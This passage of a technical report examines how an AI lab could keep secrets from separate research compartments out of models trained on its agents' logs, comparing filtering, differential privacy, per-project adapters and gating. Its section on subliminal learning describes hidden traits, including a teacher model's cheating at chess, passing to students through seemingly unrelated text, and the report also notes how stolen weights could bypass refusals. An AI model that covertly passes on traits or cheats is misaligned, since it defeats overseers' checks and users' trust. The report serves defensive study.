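Careless redaction could undo this benefit. If the lab redacts the recipe file at the start of a transcript but misses the 0.70 in the script further down, the model can no longer copy the number from the file and is more likely to memorise it, as with the codes in the bank experiment. Dropping the whole transcript, or applying the mask to every later use of the file, avoids the problem. Rewriting can also turn one surviving copy into hundreds of passages, so the lab would have to filter again afterwards.

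### Removing a subject and removing a recipe

The best evidence that filtering works comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons. To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the main training data, passed without further checks.

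The strictest version of the filter deleted every flagged document. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which kept those that only looked dangerous. This reduced the share of documents deleted at that stage from 9.4 to 5 per cent. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

The filtered models did about as well as chance on questions about the removed subject when they could not see a list of possible answers, and they lost no measurable general ability. The researchers then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the missing material for 10,000 steps. The models still substantially resisted learning it, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke one such safeguard but did not affect the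 filtered models.

The filtered models could still use a relevant passage when the researchers put it in the prompt. This is a weakness for biological weapons, but a lab that keeps recipes in a document store wants this behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest such an arrangement, with a database that the model can consult only when it works for trusted users. They also tried adding documents that a language model had rewritten with false biology. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, which is another reason not to replace secret values with false ones.

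These results transfer only partly to ALPINE's recipe. Dangerous biology has its own vocabulary, but almost every transcript about training a model contains the words "learning rate". O'Brien and colleagues could also delete more than necessary because they wanted to keep the whole subject out of the model, whereas the lab wants its model to choose learning rates well without retaining one particular choice.

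A log filter also has to meet a stricter standard, because it fails if ALPINE's recipe is the one fact that gets through. One of the biology tests has 1,076 questions, so a model that had learned a single dangerous fact would gain less than 0.1 percentage points and still be judged ignorant of the subject.

Resistance to later fine-tuning, on the other hand, should be easier to achieve for a recipe than for a whole subject. To restore a subject, an attacker needs a large collection of text on it, and the documents and tests O'Brien and colleagues used reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce. A rival could fine-tune a model on ALPINE's recipe only if they already had it, in which case they wouldn't need the model. If no trace of the recipe reached the weights, fine-tuning can't revive it, though the rival could still use the model's general skill to search for a good schedule.

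O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but poorly for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. A learning-rate drop at 70 per cent is precise knowledge, but a general preference for late drops is closer to a tendency and might survive even if the lab removes every transcript that states the figure.

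### When the model's own work enters the logs

O'Brien and colleagues started from untrained weights, but a lab that updates last year's model starts from weights that may already contain the recipe. Filtering this year's logs does not remove it from those weights. Going back to an older model does not solve the problem either, because last year's model wrote some of the logs the older model would be trained on, and those logs may contain the recipe too.

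Suppose the first merged model learned ALPINE's recipe. When a SUMMIT employee asks the model for a training script, it sets the drop at 0.70 without mentioning ALPINE, and the transcript gets a SUMMIT tag. The next year the lab decides to protect the recipe and leaves all of ALPINE's logs out of training. The other 39 compartments have 195,000 transcripts. If 1 per cent of them contain a script with the same schedule, the recipe appears in 1,950 transcripts, more than six times as many as before. None of these has the recipe file in its context, which makes the model more likely to memorise the recipe.

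Labeling everything the merged model writes with all 40 compartments, as the high-water mark requires, would stop this, but SUMMIT's staff could then not read their own agents' work. The lab could also record which model wrote each passage and train only on text from people and from models never exposed to restricted logs. Since agents now write much of the material, that might leave little to train on.

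Researchers have measured this kind of inheritance in distillation. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that distilled students memorised less than half as much training data as models that learned from the data directly. Students that trained on the teacher's written answers, as agents trained on logs do, inherited 2.7 times as many examples peculiar to the teacher as students that trained on its probabilities. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students could reproduce part of the private text that their teacher had memorised. Each generation of agents may therefore forget some secrets, but the lab can't rely on it to forget a recipe that agents keep using.

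Meta has had a related problem with other companies' models. The Information reported that internal guidelines restrict how engineers in Meta's applied AI engineering division use the coding tools Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. One memo told teams to pause some tasks because the tools' output might get into Meta's training data, which could cause "serious escalations with partner companies". The guidelines date from May and were still in force at the end of June, according to *Meta 严禁内部工程师使用 Claude 与 Codex* (2026) in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. A Meta spokesperson said the company had clear, strict policies on outside AI tools.

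Meta was concerned about its relations with suppliers, not leaks between its own teams, but the technical difficulty is similar because code from an outside model looks like any other code once it is in a repository. Pausing the work prevented the output from being produced. The lab could do the same by barring the merged model from projects whose logs it plans to train on.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

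In all these examples the secret appears somewhere in the text, at least as a number. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. They then train a student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal.

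*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a very large effect in a repetition with Qwen2.5-7B, an open Chinese model. Before training, the student named cats in 3.1 per cent of its answers. This rose to 91.1 per cent after training on lists from the teacher instructed to love cats, compared with 2.9 per cent after training on lists from a teacher without that instruction.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their explanation is that a teacher with a trait differs from the original model by a small change in its weights. Imitating the teacher on any task tends to move a student in the direction of that change if the student starts from the original model's weights, but there is no reason to expect this if it starts from other weights.

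Later studies disputed how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues concluded that it is fragile. They trained students with adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the main model fixed. The effect was strongest at a medium rank, a measure of how many independent changes an adapter can make, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the instructions used in its training and 12.9 per cent without them, compared with 8.9 per cent before training.

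Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak at medium rank to using one learning rate for all adapters. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the smallest adapters transferred the trait best. With 25,800 number lists, the student reached 87 per cent for cats with the smallest adapter, but only 3 per cent when all the weights were trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the trait strongly, but repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect. This matters for a lab because its logs are large and varied. Feng and colleagues also found that penalties meant to keep a model close to its original weights made the transfer stronger, so they would not protect a lab.

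In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models to test how much transfer depends on shared initial weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19 per cent did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Shared weights are therefore not necessary for transfer, but they make a large difference. A lab that trains each research model from the previous one, or from a common ancestor, meets the condition that favours transfer.

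Rewriting the logs may not help if the wrong model does it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences, some on other subjects and some criticising the animal. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in this experiment the trait could pass through faithful paraphrases, and even through text that contradicted it. A lab that rewrites transcripts into general lessons should therefore use a model from a different family that has never trained on the restricted logs.

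### Whether facts pass in the same way

Evidence that a model can pass on a favourite animal does not show that it can pass on something as detailed as a recipe. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether learned content can pass from teacher to student through text that seems unrelated to it. They gave Qwen teachers more complex traits, had them write about other things, and removed any text related to the trait. Some students trained only on the remaining text. Others also trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens at each point.

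| What the teacher had learned | Student trained on text only | Student also given probabilities | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| To predict the outputs of a small random neural network (share of variation explained) | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| To count letters | 59.8% correct, up from 27.3% | – | 95.2% |
| To answer in French if the prompt has a female name | 8.5% at the end, after 4.5 million number lists from a different teacher | 23.5%, after 90,000 lists | 95.5% |
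| To cheat at computer chess | – | 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% | Nearly all games |

The first row is the most relevant because no model could have known the random network beforehand. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. A simple linear formula explains 0.27 of the variation, so the student given the probabilities had learned some of the network's real structure. The student given only text learned to answer with four numbers, but they were useless.

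*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Student models learned about items that the teacher had memorised and the researchers had held out of the students' training data, but they again learned from the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary research logs contain only text. If a lab also stored its agents' probabilities, perhaps to make distillation more efficient, information could pass through them that no text filter can inspect.

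None of these experiments shows a student learning a specific fact, such as the 70 per cent mark, from unrelated text. The French rule is a partial exception because it links a condition to a response and passed through text alone, though weakly and after millions of examples. For now, the visible 0.70 in a SUMMIT script is a much greater danger to the recipe's secrecy than any hidden signal. A hidden signal might more plausibly pass on ALPINE's preference for late drops, which resembles the traits that students picked up in the experiments.

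### Limiting the influence of each transcript

Filters depend on recognising secrets. Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, whatever it contains. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of logs that differ in one record, *M* the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and *S* any set of possible trained models. The training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

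The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can learn about the record from the model. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. To meet this condition, a developer usually computes the gradient for each record separately, shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed size, sums the gradients, and adds random noise to the total.

The guarantee weakens when a secret appears in several records. Changing one record can multiply the probability of a given training outcome by up to e^ε, so changing *k* records can multiply it by up to e^(*k*ε). The guarantee for a group of *k* records is therefore only *k*ε, a property called group privacy. If a secret has 100 equally likely values and δ is zero, an attacker's confidence in the true value can rise from 1 per cent to at most e^(*k*ε) / (e^(*k*ε) + 99). The table shows this limit when ε is 1 per transcript.

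| Transcripts that contain the secret | ε for the whole group | Largest change in probability | Attacker's highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 4 (SUMMIT's finding) | 4 | 55 times | 36% |
| 300 (ALPINE's recipe) | 300 | about 10¹³⁰ times | practically 100% |

At an ε of 300, the model may or may not have learned the recipe, and the guarantee no longer rules it out. If δ is above zero, the guarantee is weaker still, because the allowance for failure grows exponentially with the size of the group.

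Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) shows how differential privacy at scale can make a model less useful. The language model has one billion parameters and was trained privately from the start, with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its developers tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models had some. However, VaultGemma scored 11 per cent on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40 per cent for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Its developers compare its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) suggests that differential privacy also leads models to make more false but plausible statements, which would be a serious fault in a research assistant.

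Two copies of the same sequence count as separate units under VaultGemma's guarantee. If each of ALPINE's 300 transcripts stated the recipe in only one sequence, the ε for those 300 sequences together would be 600. VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation, which is encouraging, but that result covers word-for-word copying of samples from web-scale data, not learning a fact that hundreds of work sessions restate.

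### Protecting a whole compartment

The lab could make the compartment the unit of protection, so that *D* and *D*′ differ in all of ALPINE's transcripts. An ε of 1 would then cover the recipe however often ALPINE's staff mention it. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies the same idea with individual users, because a per-record guarantee protects people less when they contribute many records. It evaluates two methods. In the first, the developer makes the per-record guarantee strict enough for group privacy to cover all of a user's records. To get an ε of 1 for a compartment with 5,000 transcripts, the lab would need an ε of 0.0002 per transcript. In the second, the developer limits each user's combined contribution to the gradient.

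The second method is more practical, but the lab has only 40 compartments. If every training step used all the logs, it would add up 40 limited contributions instead of 200,000, with the same amount of noise relative to each one. The noise could then be 5,000 times as large relative to the total. VaultGemma's developers averaged over about 518,000 sequences per step to keep the noise tolerable. The guarantee is meant to make anything that only ALPINE knows almost impossible to learn, but with 40 units, even skills that every compartment's logs demonstrate would be hard to learn. The method would suit a company with thousands of small projects much better.

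A guarantee per compartment would also hold across generations, which filters can't ensure. Nothing computed from a private model can reveal more about ALPINE's logs than the model itself does, so the guarantee also covers the scripts that the model writes for SUMMIT. It applies only to secrets that leave through the model. If an ALPINE researcher sends SUMMIT a summary, the recipe is in SUMMIT's logs from the start, and a second compartment's contribution contains it. The guarantee also weakens with each new run on ALPINE's logs. Five yearly runs, each with an ε of 1, add up to an ε of 5, and the attacker's highest possible confidence in the recipe's figure rises from 2.7 to 60 per cent.

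## Separate adapters and experts for each project

Filtering and differential privacy both limit what a single shared model learns. A lab can instead give each compartment its own set of added weights, train that set only on the compartment's logs, and load it only for people on the compartment's list. If the lab does this strictly, a SUMMIT employee never uses a weight trained on an ALPINE transcript.

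### How a low-rank adapter works

The most common kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large tables of weights. Call one of them *W*₀, with *d* rows and *k* columns. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in it. With a low-rank adapter, the developer freezes *W*₀ and trains two thin tables, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns. The layer then uses

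*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*.

The rank, *r*, is small. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096, *W*₀ contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, *B* and *A* together contain 131,072 weights, or 0.78 per cent of that number. To remove the adapter, the system stops adding *BA*, and the layer works exactly as it did before.

Such a small adapter can still store a lot. If the invented lab's model has 80 layers with seven tables of this size in each, one adapter has 73 million weights. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could hold 264 million bits. ALPINE's logs for the year contain 250 million tokens, or roughly 250 million bits. The capacity measurement comes from whole models trained from scratch and may not carry over to adapters, but an adapter clearly has room for a recipe.

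### AdapterSwap, step by step

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a system for organisations whose staff have access to different documents. The developer groups the documents by access right and splits large groups so that each adapter is quick to train. The developer then trains one adapter on each group while keeping the base model fixed.

When a user asks a question, a small model converts it into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A statistical model, fitted to sample documents from every group, ranks the adapters by how closely their training documents resemble the question. The system excludes adapters that the user is not allowed to use and adds the highest-ranked remaining adapter, or a mixture of the top two or three, to the base model. If the organisation has to delete a document, it retrains only the adapter trained on that document.

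The researchers tested the system on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access group, with four base models of about 7 billion parameters. Each model read the first half of a page and predicted the second half. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Base model | Best adapter, all permitted | Best adapter, with the right one forbidden | Best two adapters mixed, all permitted |
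|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Excluding an adapter worked on all four models. Mixing two adapters (last column) worked less well. The right adapter was one of the two in 82 to 88 per cent of cases, yet with three of the four models the mixture predicted the page worse than a system that could not use the right adapter.

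Deletion also worked. After the researchers removed documents and retrained the adapter, perplexity on those documents rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8. Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on the whole collection. If ALPINE withdrew its recipe, the lab could drop the 300 transcripts that contain it and retrain one adapter on the other 4,700. It would also have to retrain SUMMIT's adapter if Dr. Chen's summary had reached SUMMIT's logs.

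The ranking step can leak information, because the statistical model has seen samples from every group. If the system showed a user that her question closely matched a project closed to her, she would learn that the project exists and what it is about. At the invented lab, each employee belongs to one compartment, so the system can skip the ranking and load the adapter assigned to the employee's login.

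These 2024 results are a starting point. Websites are an easy case because a hotel booking page has little in common with a scientific article, whereas all 40 of the lab's compartments do research on AI models.

### A definition of correct enforcement

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, gave the idea a formal definition. They call a set of records that all require the same credentials a security domain, which is in effect a compartment. Let *S*(*u*) be the domains that user *u* may access, and *W*(*s*) the weights that training on domain *s* changed. Enforcement is correct if the system computes every answer to every user with the weights

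*W*(*S*(*u*)) = the union of *W*(*s*) over all *s* in *S*(*u*),

together with any weights that do not depend on a domain.

Read literally, this definition is too weak. If the lab fine-tunes all its weights on all its logs, every compartment has changed every weight. *W*(SUMMIT) is then the whole model, and the merged model passes. The adapters that Jayaraman and colleagues built meet a stricter condition, which has the same form as the permission check on a document. If *K*(*w*) is the set of compartments whose data changed weight *w*, the system may use *w* for user *u* only if

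*K*(*w*) ⊆ *K*(*u*).

Even this condition covers only where the weights come from. SUMMIT's adapter could still learn the recipe from a copy in SUMMIT's own logs.

Jayaraman and colleagues reject differential privacy for this purpose because, in their view, a system either enforces access control or does not, and a limit on probabilities isn't enough. They still need statistics to check that software follows the rule, so they propose an audit in which the auditor asks the same questions twice, first logged in as someone with access to a domain and then as someone without it.

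The audit uses two measures. The utility gap index is the difference in answer quality. The domain distinguishability index measures how well the auditor can separate text that the active adapter was trained on from text in other domains, using only the model's predictions. In the version used here, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five public datasets, each with 3 to 10 domains. On SimpleQA (short factual questions in ten subjects), the gap in accuracy reached about 50 percentage points and distinguishability was 0.98 or 0.99. On PubMedQA (biomedical questions), the utility gap was close to zero, although the adapters were just as separate. They had created PubMedQA's ten domains with a clustering algorithm, and the questions were so similar across domains that one domain's adapter did about as well as another's.

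The lab should expect a result closer to the second. ALPINE's adapter would probably help with many of SUMMIT's questions because both teams train language models, so a small gap would not show whether a secret had leaked. Planting a canary in each compartment's logs would be a better test.

### When one person may use several adapters

Someone cleared for both ALPINE and SUMMIT should be able to use what both adapters learned. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways to do this: running both adapters and averaging their outputs inside the model, merging the two adapters' weights into one adapter, and training a new adapter on the data of both domains. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the answers are for a user with access to two domains than for a user without it.

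| Model and dataset | Outputs averaged | Weights merged | New adapter trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SimpleQA | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| Llama, GPQA (science questions) | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| Mistral, SimpleQA | 27 | 21 | 62 |
| Mistral, GPQA | 16 | 8 | 51 |

In the first two columns, access control held, but the permitted user got worse answers because the adapters interfered with each other. With more than two domains, averaging the outputs caused what the researchers call catastrophic degradation, and merging the weights caused a slower decline. Training a new adapter for each combination avoids this interference, but *n* domains have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Forty domains have about 1.1 trillion, though a real organisation would need very few of them.

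*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested a popular explanation of the interference, that the adapters change the weights in overlapping directions. It separated each change into a direction and a size, then compared ordinary averaging with averaging the directions and sizes separately. If overlap were the main cause, the second method should have done better. With two SimpleQA domains, Llama answered about 0.5 per cent of questions correctly and Mistral about 1.2 per cent under both methods.

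Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the interference probably arises in the layers' shared internal representations, which simple angles between weights do not describe. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the adapters had learned so little about SimpleQA that interference had almost no performance to damage.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also measured distinguishability, which was about 0.61 for pairs of domains, but they read it the opposite way from Jayaraman's team. Jayaraman's team treats a high score as confirmation for an auditor that the right adapter is active. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues treat any score above 0.5 as a warning, because the model's behaviour reveals something about its training data, and they do not present their system as strict isolation. Both readings make sense, since an auditor wants to recognise ALPINE's adapter, but an attacker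 who gained access to it could use the same signal to test whether a particular document was in ALPINE's logs.

Another system, *AC-LoRA*, also chooses adapters by permission and relevance, but merges their responses according to each adapter's relevance to the question, which needs no extra training. It is less clear whether this would help someone combine ALPINE's schedule with SUMMIT's finding, since each adapter contains only half of the information the inference requires.

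### Gating knowledge that is still in the weights

All the adapter systems above rely on separation, meaning that the weights that produce the answer don't contain the forbidden knowledge. Gating leaves the knowledge in those weights and uses some other mechanism to keep it out of the answer, a difference that matters most when someone steals the weights.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, October 2026) describes key-gated routing, which combines the two despite its name. The developer trains one adapter on private text and another on the same text with personal details masked. A small gating network sends prompts that start with a secret token to the first adapter and all other prompts to the second. In tests with Enron emails, European human rights cases and Yelp reviews, on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the gating network always chose the right adapter.

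A user without the key therefore gets answers from an adapter that never saw the masked details, so clever wording cannot extract them from it. A stolen key works until the organisation revokes it, and the method does not address misuse by someone who holds a valid key. The threat model also assumes attackers see only the model's output. A thief who had the adapter files could attach the revealing adapter without the key. A lab that already checks logins could choose the adapter using an ordinary permissions table, which is simpler to audit than a trained network.

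Role-conditioned refusal is the simplest form of gating, in which the model is told who is asking and must decline requests that person's role forbids. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about databases. Each database had four roles, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables, and models had to either write a query or reply "Access Denied". GPT-4o-mini, then a small OpenAI model, correctly refused 71 per cent of forbidden requests on one dataset and 76 per cent on the other. When a second copy of the model checked each query against the policy, these figures rose to 86 and 95 per cent. Longer and more complex policies made every system less reliable.

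Current models would probably do better, but the task was also easier than protecting research secrets. A database query lists the tables and columns it uses, so the researchers could label the correct decisions with an ordinary program that checked each query against the policy. That wouldn't work for a question about when to lower a learning rate, because its wording doesn't show which compartment it involves.

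Two other methods act on a model's activations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces distinguishable activations under different permissions. They average the activations for each permission to get an anchor, *c*. When a user asks a question, the system measures how far its activation, *h*, lies from the user's anchor. It lets close ones through, refuses distant ones, and moves those in between:

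*h*′ = *h* + α(*c*(own) − *h*) − β Σ(*c*(forbidden) − *h*).

The first correction pulls the activation towards the user's own anchor, and the second pushes it away from the forbidden ones. On 11,000 questions about a company with five departments, this reduced the success rate of impersonation attacks from about 90 per cent to 8–10 per cent on three models. Writing the rules into the prompt reduced it only to about 30 per cent. But if one attempt in ten succeeds and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

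*Permit* comes from an overlapping group. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found that a few directions account for most of the change that permissions make to the activations. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions covered 80 per cent of it. Their method projects each activation onto a small set of learned directions, *z* = *Rh*, adjusts *z* according to the user's permission to get *z*′, and converts the difference back:

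*h*′ = *h* + α*R*ᵀ(*z*′ − *z*).

The model itself stays frozen. In tests on medical-system records with four roles and four permission levels for each, between 0 and 2.5 per cent of answers leaked restricted information. The prompt contained the records, so the tests measured how a model handles documents it can read, not whether it leaks secrets stored in its weights. The method could still be useful when a cleared agent has ALPINE files open and must write something for SUMMIT.

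| Method | Where ALPINE's knowledge is when SUMMIT asks | What a thief with all the files could do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | In a file that the system has not loaded | Load any adapter that is not encrypted |
| Key-gated adapters | In an adapter that the gate has not chosen | Attach the revealing adapter without a key |
| Trained refusals | In the weights in use | Fine-tune the refusals away |
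| Activation anchors | In the weights in use | Run the model without the correction |
| Permit | In the prompt, as tested, or in the weights if the lab used a merged model | Run the model without the correction |

On a merged model, none of the last three methods would reduce what a thief gets. Separate adapters would reduce it only if the lab also stores them separately. An adapter is a file, so the lab can encrypt it with the key that its compartment has under RAND's level 4. A thief who obtained the base model and SUMMIT's key would then get one adapter instead of 40.

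### Removable parts of a single network

Adapters add knowledge to a finished model. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, directs knowledge to chosen parts of a network during training, so that the developer can cut those parts out afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method with selective gradient masking, which reserves some of the weights in every layer for a restricted subject. Text labelled as restricted passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights. For text labelled as harmless, the developer switches off the reserved weights, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero to remove the restricted knowledge.

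The method is designed for missing labels. Once labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates them too, an effect known as absorption. To measure how much still reaches the other weights, Shilov and colleagues defined leakage as

leakage = (restricted tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled restricted tokens in the training data).

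They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to a reserved set of weights. When 20 per cent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model with those weights removed knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second token count to the first, was therefore 0.0067. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. A filter has a leakage of 1 by this definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

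Suppose 60 of the 300 transcripts that contain ALPINE's recipe had lost their tags. At a leakage of 0.02, the shared weights would learn as much from them as from 1.2 ordinary transcripts. This estimate is optimistic because Spanish text is plentiful and distinctive, and absorption may work less well for one number in a script. The estimate also leaves out copies of the schedule in correctly tagged SUMMIT transcripts.

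In a second experiment, Shilov's team confined biology knowledge to reserved weights in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After they removed those weights, retraining took 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. The method used about 5 or 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same general ability.

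Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They added four small modules to every layer of an 800-million-parameter model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private code. The training data contained 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million for each specialist subject. They compared GRAM with five separate models trained on filtered data, and with LoRA adapters on a base model trained only on general text.

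The scores in the table are compute ratios. A score of 0.5 means the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model, trained on everything, did halfway through its training.

| Method | General text | Subjects switched on | Subjects switched off | Switched off, then briefly retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five filtered models | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
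| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The filtered models never saw the specialist text, but they scored about the same as models with the subject switched off, because a model can learn much of what it needs to predict specialist text from general text. A score of about 0.5 for a switched-off subject therefore doesn't mean that half the specialist knowledge leaked. The effect differs by subject. With only virology switched on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp but 0.76 on cybersecurity. Research compartments are probably more like cybersecurity than Lisp, since much of what their staff know is also in published papers.

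In this experiment, LoRA did slightly better than GRAM at removal. It is also stricter in principle, because the adapters were trained on a frozen base and specialist text never changed a shared weight. GRAM was set up here to let half of the specialist batches update the shared weights as well as the module, which improves performance but breaks the condition *K*(*w*) ⊆ *K*(*u*).

GRAM was better in two other tests. When the researchers removed half the labels, subjects that were switched off scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA (lower is better). With all four modules on, GRAM's score for general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90, while Roland and colleagues found that LoRA's fell from 0.95 to 0.76 with all four adapters on. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, GRAM still separated topics when the number of modules rose from 4 to 20, but the invented lab would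 need 40.

GRAM is harder to fit into a lab's routine than separate adapters. The researchers had all the data when training began, but a lab opens new compartments throughout the year and can train an adapter for each as it appears. They tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and did not test how the separation is affected by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the stages at which a lab would most likely use its logs.

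A third design uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, lets organisations train experts separately on data they don't want to share, each alongside a frozen public model. A developer then joins the experts into one model and can leave any of them out when the model runs. An expert is much larger than a typical adapter and can learn more. It meets the stricter condition as long as its private data never changes the public model.

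None of these designs removes secrets that the base model already contains. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested gradient masking on a mixture-of-experts model that had already learned about dangerous biology. With the new experts removed, the model still scored 68.4 per cent on a test of that subject. Masking kept new text out of the original experts but did not remove what they had already learned. A lab that builds on last year's merged model would first have to remove the old secrets from it.

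### Forty adapters at the invented lab

The lab could start from a base model that has never trained on restricted logs and train one rank-16 adapter for each of its 40 compartments. Together the adapters would add about 31 per cent to the weights it stores. Each would learn from 250 million tokens, about five times as many as an average AdapterSwap adapter. The training job for ALPINE would need access only to ALPINE's logs, so nobody would have to approve an exception to RAND's rules on copying from several compartments.

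To check for leaks, the lab could plant one canary in each compartment and test every adapter for the other 39 canaries. Software can run these 1,560 tests overnight. Checking combinations is harder. For each pair of adapters that staff use together, someone should check that the two still work and that the combination doesn't reveal something neither project's staff should know. Forty adapters make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. At an hour per pair, checking all the pairs would take one specialist about 20 working weeks.

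An agent cleared for both ALPINE and SUMMIT can legitimately work out that the lab will introduce its science text after 14 trillion tokens. Under the high-water mark rule, the transcript of its session belongs to both compartments. The lab can't use that transcript to train ALPINE's adapter or SUMMIT's, because most people who use either are cleared for only one. It could train a third adapter for people cleared for both, but then the fewest users would benefit from the sessions that combine the most knowledge.

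Cleared agents are a particular risk because one agent may work for several teams in a day. The system has to choose adapters for each task based on the permissions of the person who will read the result, not the agent's own. If an agent loads both the SUMMIT and ALPINE adapters to answer a SUMMIT employee, it gives her indirect access to ALPINE.

The lab will also face pressure to add a shared adapter, because every team's agents have to fix crashed runs and read error messages, and learning this separately 40 times seems wasteful. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues put a shared adapter underneath the separate ones. If the lab trained the shared adapter on all its logs, however, every employee would use weights trained on every compartment's work. The lab would again have a merged model, though the merged part would be a smaller file. By the earlier estimate, that file could hold 264 million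 bits, far more than the lab's 4,000 secrets would need.

A safer shared adapter would be trained only on unrestricted sessions, or on general lessons that each compartment had rewritten and checked before release. Secrecy would then depend on how well the sessions and lessons were filtered.

The ten people with access to all 40 compartments gain the least from separate adapters. Mixing even two adapters often works badly. The best alternative is to train a new adapter on all the data these people may see, but that again puts all 40 compartments in one model.

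### How much research skill separation costs

An adapter trained separately still learns common skills, such as fixing broken scripts, because agents in every compartment use them. It loses most on skills that are rare in each compartment but useful in all of them. Suppose an unusual hardware fault appears in 80 of the lab's transcripts a year, two in each compartment. A merged model could learn from all 80 diagnoses, which would cover different software and different causes. SUMMIT's adapter would have only two, and might learn the details of those cases without learning how to recognise the fault in general.

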